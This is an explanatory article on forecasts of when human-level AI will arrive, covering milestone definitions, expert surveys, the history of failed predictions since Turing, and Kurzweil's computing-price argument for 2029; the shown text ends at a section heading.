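# When human-level AI will arrive: predictions, surveys and models

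## What "human-level AI" means and how its arrival is forecast

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people across the range of mental work, from writing and programming to planning and scientific research. Many people call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree about what would count. Since the 1950s, researchers, inventors and professional forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, and people in the field call such a forecast a timeline.

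A forecast date for human-level AI means little until one knows which milestone it refers to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of machines outdoing people in every occupation by 2116. Most of the milestones that forecasters use differ by more than the choice between "task" and "occupation".

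### The milestones

The oldest is a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). It replaced the question "Can machines think?", because answering that from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game's standard form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

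Machines now pass a short version of this test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analyzed 1,023 five-minute games played by students and paid online participants. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona the figure fell to 36%, not significantly better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The size of this drop weakens the case for reading the result as a measure of intelligence. Most judges made small talk, and they cited style and conversational flow far more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their verdicts.

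The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on a much harder version of the Turing test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, whereas the longest games that Jones and Bergen ran lasted 15 minutes. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer does this by the end of 2029.

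Kurzweil's definition of AGI covers more than conversation. In an email published by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2024), Kurzweil described it as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and kept his forecast of 2029. He added that matching the best human poets is a higher bar and might take longer. The definition requires only the ability of a competent person, but it covers every cognitive task, so a critic could dispute a claim that AGI has arrived by finding a single task that educated people can do and the machine can't.

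AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, asks about two stricter milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Respondents place them about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

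The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and practiced forecasters, works with something closer to a job specification. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
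- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is easier than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work, requires only nine-tenths of the tasks and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. The comparison with Kurzweil's AGI is less clear. The panel's standard of skill is higher, but Kurzweil's wording allows no exceptions, so a system could meet either definition and fail the other. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

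Other forecasters predict when AI research will be automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Reaching it requires what the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group calls a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks Top-Expert-Dominating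 AI.

Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than automating every profession. Forecasters care about it because it might speed up the automation of other professions. They call such a rapid acceleration an intelligence explosion.

### Feasible, adopted, physical

The instructions for both HLMI and FAOL include the sentence "Think feasibility, not adoption." For the narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues defined feasible to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. By this standard, full automation of labor could arrive while every surgeon and truck driver still has a job. Hospitals might not trust the machines, regulators might not license them, or too few might have been built. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence about whether such a milestone has been reached.

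The same distinction matters in bets. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in which a task counts as feasible if it would take around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company has tried it. The expert panel requires slightly more, since its AGI must be on sale, but it does not require that many people buy it.

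The milestones in this section differ more sharply on physical work, which only HLMI and FAOL cover. A machine that knows everything about electrical wiring still needs a body that can get behind the plaster, and that body must be cheap enough to undercut an electrician. The respondents in 2023 expected all but six of 39 narrower tasks to be feasible within ten years. The exceptions included installing the wiring in a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI has since produced a proof for one of those problems.

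### What AI can do in December 2026

That proof came in September 2026, when OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model found the proof, and OpenAI then used its public model GPT-6 Astra to put it into formal language and verify it, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It did less well at using a computer for office work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

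AI's ability in software is usually measured by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released early that year. The uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to be informative. Horizons are considerably shorter at higher success rates. In May, Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which cites a measurement by the research organization METR.

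AI performance on ordinary office work has improved more steadily. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend holds, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only for work of "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than outperforming nine out of ten professionals.

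AI research is further along. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, and that by August 2026 it was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

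In September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither offered a definition, as the AGI Society points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing breadth with level of skill. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Those models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it speeds up work he could do anyway but has no creative spark of its own.

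| Milestone | Standard the machine must meet | Physical work? | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes | Pass as a person in a short chat | No | Passed |
| Turing test, Kurzweil–Kapor rules | Pass as a person in two-hour interviews | No | Deadline at the end of 2029 |
| Kurzweil's AGI | An educated person, at any mental task | No | Disputed |
| Automated Coder | Worth more to an AI company than its human software engineers | No | Near |
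| Superhuman AI Researcher | Worth more than a team of the best human researchers | No | Not reached; people still set direction |
| Expert panel's AGI | The 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks, at up to five times the cost | No | Not reached |
| HLMI and FAOL | Every worker, at lower cost | Yes | Not reached |

### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters express a timeline as a probability distribution over the years in which the milestone might arrive, rather than as a single year. People usually summarize the distribution with three points. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, a 50% chance by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2080. The middle figure, 2036, is the median, which is the number that appears in headlines.

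A median of 2036 leaves out most of what this forecaster believes. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2029, barely three years away, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2080 or never. The seven years before the median have a 40% probability, nearly 6% a year, and the 44 years after it have another 40%, less than 1% a year. A second forecaster could have the same median but be almost sure of a date between 2034 and 2039, and would have quite different reasons to worry or to wait.

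The median can also move later without any new argument. Suppose 2029 ends without human-level AI. The forecaster removes the 10% probability assigned to the period up to then and rescales the rest to total 100%. If the probability is spread evenly between the stated years, the new median is about 2041, five years later than the old one.

Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He has since moved to much earlier dates.

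Group forecasts also require combining individual answers. AI Impacts collects three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fits a smooth curve through them and averages the curves across respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment. The survey's 2047 forecast is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. The expert panel instead reports its members' median answer.

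Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to them. Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that science continues without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. The panel's years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the dates would be later.

### Compute and the kinds of evidence

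Many forecasts start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 times 0.52. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day.

Besides improvements in hardware, researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters often multiply the amount of compute by this gain in efficiency to get a single quantity, effective compute. If a company doubles its compute while better methods halve the amount needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

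Epoch AI, a research group, divides forecasts into those based on judgment and those based on an explicit model. The first group includes predictions by individuals such as Kurzweil, surveys of AI researchers, panels, and prediction markets. Models extrapolate a measurable quantity, such as computing power or the time horizon, to a level that the modeler equates with human ability. Both approaches can be tested using forecasts old enough to check against events.

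## Dates predicted from the 1950s to 2012

The oldest forecasts are the easiest to check, because most of their deadlines have passed. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and put the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. He also found that some of the most quoted predictions were less bold than their reputation suggests, and that the supposed author of one denied making it.

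### From Turing to Vinge

Turing's 1950 forecast concerned only his game of typed conversation. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play it so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The clearest demonstration came about 25 years late, when GPT-4.5 met this standard in Jones and Bergen's experiment even without being told to adopt a persona.

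Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view. He thought the necessary hardware would become available and that the main problem was programming. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day could finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred the idea of writing a simpler program, modeled on a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every intellectual field, but he gave no date for this.

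Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted something close to human-level AI in a 1960 essay, often cited from a 1965 reprint. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes Simon's example. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are better at both. Simon was separating feasibility from adoption, much as AI Impacts does in its surveys.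 His forecast of feasibility failed, as did a bolder one in the same essay, that machines would probably match the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years.

Simon disagreed. In a 1994 interview he maintained that all his predictions had come true except one from 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Such claims are hard to refute when the predictions are loosely worded. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to establish how accurate old long-range forecasts had been and found many of them too imprecise to judge.

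The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, and he revised his estimate several times. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would design better machines and set off an explosive development in science. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates have passed. The 1965 statement counts only a little against him, since a forecaster who calls something slightly more likely than not should be wrong almost half the time. The 1959 and 1970 ranges are worse failures because he meant them to allow for error.

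Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that meant by 1997. Critics more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print and later called it "made up". There is good reason to believe him, because the article contains other serious errors. Its author, the journalist Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without guidance. Minsky recalled that his real view at the time had been "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser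 found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981.

Many early forecasters went wrong because they believed that all intelligent behavior rested on the same principles as good chess, and that scientists would soon work out how people think. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had seen that methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones. A few forecasters had been cautious from the start. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work in partnership for 15 years before machines could do the thinking alone, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

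In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the processing power of the brain by 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument about machines that design better machines. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

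### A database of predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the bold ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

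Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it 50% likelihood, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some forecasts were for only a partial AI or for a superintelligent one, and he didn't adjust those dates because the two kinds were about equally common. A phrase like "within thirty years" might describe a range or an end point, so he judged from the surrounding text. The collection includes his own 2007 forecast, which put AI in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong counted himself as a non-expert and said he no longer stood by that date.

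The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven forecasters chose dates after 2100. The largest group, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a forecaster's work sound important but too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career.

A forecaster can also keep moving the predicted date later in good faith. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and who learns nothing new as the years pass, will always put the median about 23 years ahead, which would look evasive over a long career.

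Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, but human-level AI arrives only once, and most people who predict it get no feedback. Forecasting is also harder when the remaining work requires a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar project will take, whereas mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they cannot schedule an insight. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 whose age suggested to them that a solution was probably not close. They argued that a forecast based on steady effort, such as one based on when computers will reach a certain speed, is sound only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is necessary, which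 many forecasters had not done.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed another explanation for the dates. His Maes-Garreau law, named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, holds that people predict a momentous technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes. For AI, the suspicion is that forecasters hope a superhuman machine will save them from death.

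Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. They subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero. Some of those 12 would be chance matches, since anyone in their late fifties who gives the usual answer of twenty-odd years will appear to fit the law.

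AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a simpler check on an edited version of the same data. If the law held, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, with a 30-year-old putting AI about fifty years away and a 70-year-old much nearer. The correlation between age and predicted wait was close to zero (−0.017), so forecasters' ages don't explain the dates, though individuals may still be guilty of wishful thinking.

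### Errors in the 2012 study

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging conclusion was that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions. They reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of 33 non-expert predictions. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that the comparison came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

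The spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. The label seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts, and exactly 62 entries had it. As a result, Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others.

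Predictions differ clearly by the forecaster's line of work. The table combines AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000 with percentages that Armstrong calculated for Grace's correction. "AGI researchers" work specifically on general intelligence. Each median is the year from which the forecasters' statements imply that human-level AI is more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
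|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The differences between the groups refute the claim that expertise has no visible effect on the date a person gives. But the groups are tiny, and the differences don't show who is right.

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions which had already failed looked much like the collection as a whole, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions,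 two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the rest, and if they don't, forecasting habits have probably changed.

AI Impacts found that people writing before and after 2000 predicted AI in a similar number of years, with differences small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and a forecaster who assumed the constant 3% chance would show the same pattern. However, all six predictions from before 1980 gave AI less time to arrive than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

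The editing mattered less. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other things, and added a few missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. The median year, using Armstrong's method of interpreting the statements, stayed at 2030.

### Who publishes a date

The collection also has a bias toward early dates that editing can't remove, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a researcher who later collects predictions from the books will find only the early dates.

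Record-keeping can add to the distortion. The original database recorded the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but had no entry for Kapor's side. Early skeptics are also missing because, as Armstrong points out in his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), doubters in the first decades of computing tended to call AI impossible rather than distant, which left no date to record.

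Optimism also affects who becomes an expert, since people who believe that machines will soon think are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on this effect, because the AGI researchers might instead know something that the others don't. The forecasters also aren't independent. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of the predictions come from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012.

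These problems affect surveys less, because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to announce. When AI Impacts matched surveys with public statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was up to a decade. The difference was greater in the early years. In a 1972 survey of more than 60 British and American computer scientists, 42% correctly expected machines to take more than fifty years to reach adult human level, though hardly anyone quotes them.

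### What failed dates are evidence of

Until human-level AI exists, every predicted date that passes is wrong, whatever method produced it. There would be a long run of wrong predictions whether it was two years away or two hundred. The record therefore can't show that present forecasts are wrong, and Simon's mistake in 1960 is no reason to add twenty years to a forecast made in 2026.

The record of past predictions is a reason to doubt confident forecasts. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and Minsky wrote that he was "convinced", yet both were wrong. Forecasters' dates also lie fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong by decades, though nobody can yet tell which. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that such forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative when taken together. Armstrong and Sotala recommended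 much greater uncertainty about any date, which allows for earlier arrival as well as later. The median date in their own collection is 2030, so about half of its predictions cannot yet be tested.

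## Kurzweil's 2029 prediction

Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Like Moravec, he started from the falling price of computing, while most early forecasters relied on intuition about how much work remained. His prediction is the best-known of the older forecasts whose deadline has not yet passed.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* credits Kurzweil with inventing the first scanner that could interpret any typeface and a machine that read aloud to blind people. He began charting the progress of computers to time the release of his own products. He later went to work on AI at Google.

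### From a fifty-year range to a single year

Kurzweil's first forecast was much vaguer. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he wrote that sometime between 2020 and 2070 computers would pass Turing's test so clearly that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question it. He expected disputed reports of a pass to start in the first decade of the 2000s, with critics complaining that the judges were naive or the conversations too short. He thought people would argue over these reports for at least several decades.

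In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced his earlier range of dates with a deadline, predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated the prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He predicts what he calls the Singularity for 2045, by which time he expects people to have expanded their intelligence millions of times over by merging with AI.

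According to Kurzweil, Stanford University held a conference about his prediction in 2000, and the experts who attended expected human-level AI to take a century. His accounts differ on how many people attended and how many thought it would happen eventually. In the Science Friday radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that about a thousand people came and all of them thought it would. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he said that there were several hundred experts and about 80% thought it would. The evidence for the story is Kurzweil's own account. Vinge had also published a similar forecast in 1993, with 2030 as the likely latest date, so Kurzweil was less alone in his prediction than the story suggests.

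*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) is a republished 2005 review of Kurzweil's book by the economist John Quiggin, with the added subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Some forecasters have pushed their dates back in this way, but Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date he gave in 1999, which is now three years away.

### The argument from computing prices

Kurzweil's argument has four steps:

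1. Plot how many calculations per second a dollar buys, after inflation, for the best-value computers since 1939, and extend the line.
2. Estimate how many calculations per second a computer needs to do what a human brain does.
3. Find the year when a cheap computer, usually one costing $1,000, will reach that speed.
4. Allow some further years for the software.

In 2005, these steps led Kurzweil to predict the $1,000 computer for around 2020, according to Fourmilab's review. According to Wikipedia's summary of the book, he also predicted an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, followed by a computer that would pass the Turing test by the end of the decade.

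Each step up the chart's logarithmic scale means ten times as much computing per dollar, so growth at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line. Kurzweil often sums up the chart as a 75-quadrillionfold gain in computing per dollar since 1939. That is about 56 doublings (2<sup>56</sup> ≈ 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) in 85 years, or one every 18 months.

This total fits the endpoint of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, but Kurzweil's figures elsewhere give a smaller gain. On Science Friday he went from 0.000007 to 135 billion, an increase of about 19 quadrillion times, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* gives 20 quadrillion. The difference hardly affects the trend, since 19 quadrillion is still 54 doublings. Progress has lately been a little faster than the average. Kurzweil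 writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was finishing the 2024 book as when the 2005 one came out, or one doubling every 16 months.

The chart's measurements are rougher than its line suggests. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's newer book by a blogger who built a career on making programs run faster, notes that a "calculation" is an imprecise unit, since one instruction might take one tick of a computer's clock and another six. Speeds from before 1970 are conversions from a different measure. The last two points are Google chips that customers can only rent, so their prices are estimates. The line is also flat between 1978 and 1988. Even so, the reviewer's own fit gave a doubling every 18.4 months, and a tenfold error at one end of the chart would change the average doubling time by only about a month.

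Kurzweil explains the line with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He sees Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as only the latest case. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he counted four technologies that had driven exponential growth before Moore's law. Relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to single transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he expects something else to take over when transistors can shrink no further.

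*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and ignored the many technologies that have not followed the law. This is a good objection to a general law of progress, but it weakens the 2029 forecast less, because that forecast requires only that computing has kept improving.

### How many calculations is a brain worth?

In his 1990 book, Kurzweil estimated human vision alone at 100 trillion multiplications per second, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. By 1999 he had estimated the whole brain at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, by multiplying 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second for each.

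In 2005 he approached the question differently. He took parts of the brain that researchers had already imitated in software, asked how much computing the imitation needed and scaled up to the whole organ:

- Moravec estimated that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so the total is roughly 10<sup>14</sup>.
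- Lloyd Watts, who builds simulations of hearing, needed 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10<sup>14</sup>.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, took 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons that makes 10<sup>15</sup>.

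Kurzweil then adopted 10<sup>16</sup> to be conservative. Copying a particular person's mind might require simulating individual neurons in detail, for which he allowed 10<sup>19</sup>. The agreement among the three estimates is mildly reassuring, but they all assume that the parts of the brain nobody had imitated, including those used for reasoning, need about as much computing for their size as the parts already imitated.

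In his 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the figure at 10<sup>14</sup>. He recalls defending the same number against Minsky in 1993, according to Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a set of notes on the book.

The table shows when $1,000 buys each amount of computing. The dates are calculated from Kurzweil's figures of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2023 and a doubling every 16 months. Using his other endpoint, half a trillion, would make the future dates a year or two earlier.

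| Where Kurzweil gave the estimate | Calculations per second | Year $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | about 2033 |
| 2005 book, working figure | 10<sup>16</sup> | about 2031 |
| 2005 book, detailed simulation of neurons | 10<sup>19</sup> | about 2045 |
| 2024 book | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 2022 |
| 2024 radio interview | 10<sup>12</sup> | about 2014 |

With Kurzweil's 2005 working figure, the hardware arrives two years after the deadline, leaving no time for software, whereas with his 2024 figure it arrived in 2022, seven years ahead. The hundredfold cut therefore kept the forecast on schedule. Kurzweil had grounds for the cut, since his 2005 calculations gave 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> before he rounded up. But the estimate has changed by a factor of 200 across his books while the date has stayed the same, which makes it hard to believe that the date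 depends on the estimate.

The figure in the last row is odder. Kurzweil said on Science Friday that he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to match a person and that this would happen in 2029. At the price he had just quoted, that much computing would cost about seven dollars. He may have meant a trillion per second per dollar, the unit of his chart. In that case, $100 would buy the 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second given in the 2024 book, and the year would be about 2027. Darren Orf (2026), in *Popular Mechanics*, repeated the trillion as the basis of the 1999 forecast, although the figure in the 1999 book is 20,000 times larger.

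### A line that was supposed to curve upward

Hardware fell behind Kurzweil's expectations. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $7,300 in 2023 dollars) would match the brain's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. Even in 2023, that much money bought only about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, a twentieth of the target.

The shortfall arose because Kurzweil expected the doublings to come faster. In 2005 he wrote that if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so he expected one about every ten months. At the rate in the 2024 book, the same mistake would delay the Singularity by 13 years.

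The effect on 2045 is larger. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil reached that date. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10<sup>26</sup>, about the capacity of all living human brains, by the mid-2040s. By then, he expected each year's new computers to have a billion times the power of all human intelligence, which he took to mark the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion.

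Getting from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes 30 doublings. At 16 months each, they take 40 years and end in the 2070s. Kurzweil now calls his chart "an absolutely straight line", which rules out the acceleration his original calculation required, but he has kept the 2045 date. The 2029 forecast depends much less on the curve, because each tenfold increase in computing takes only four or five years.

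### Software and the "complexity brake"

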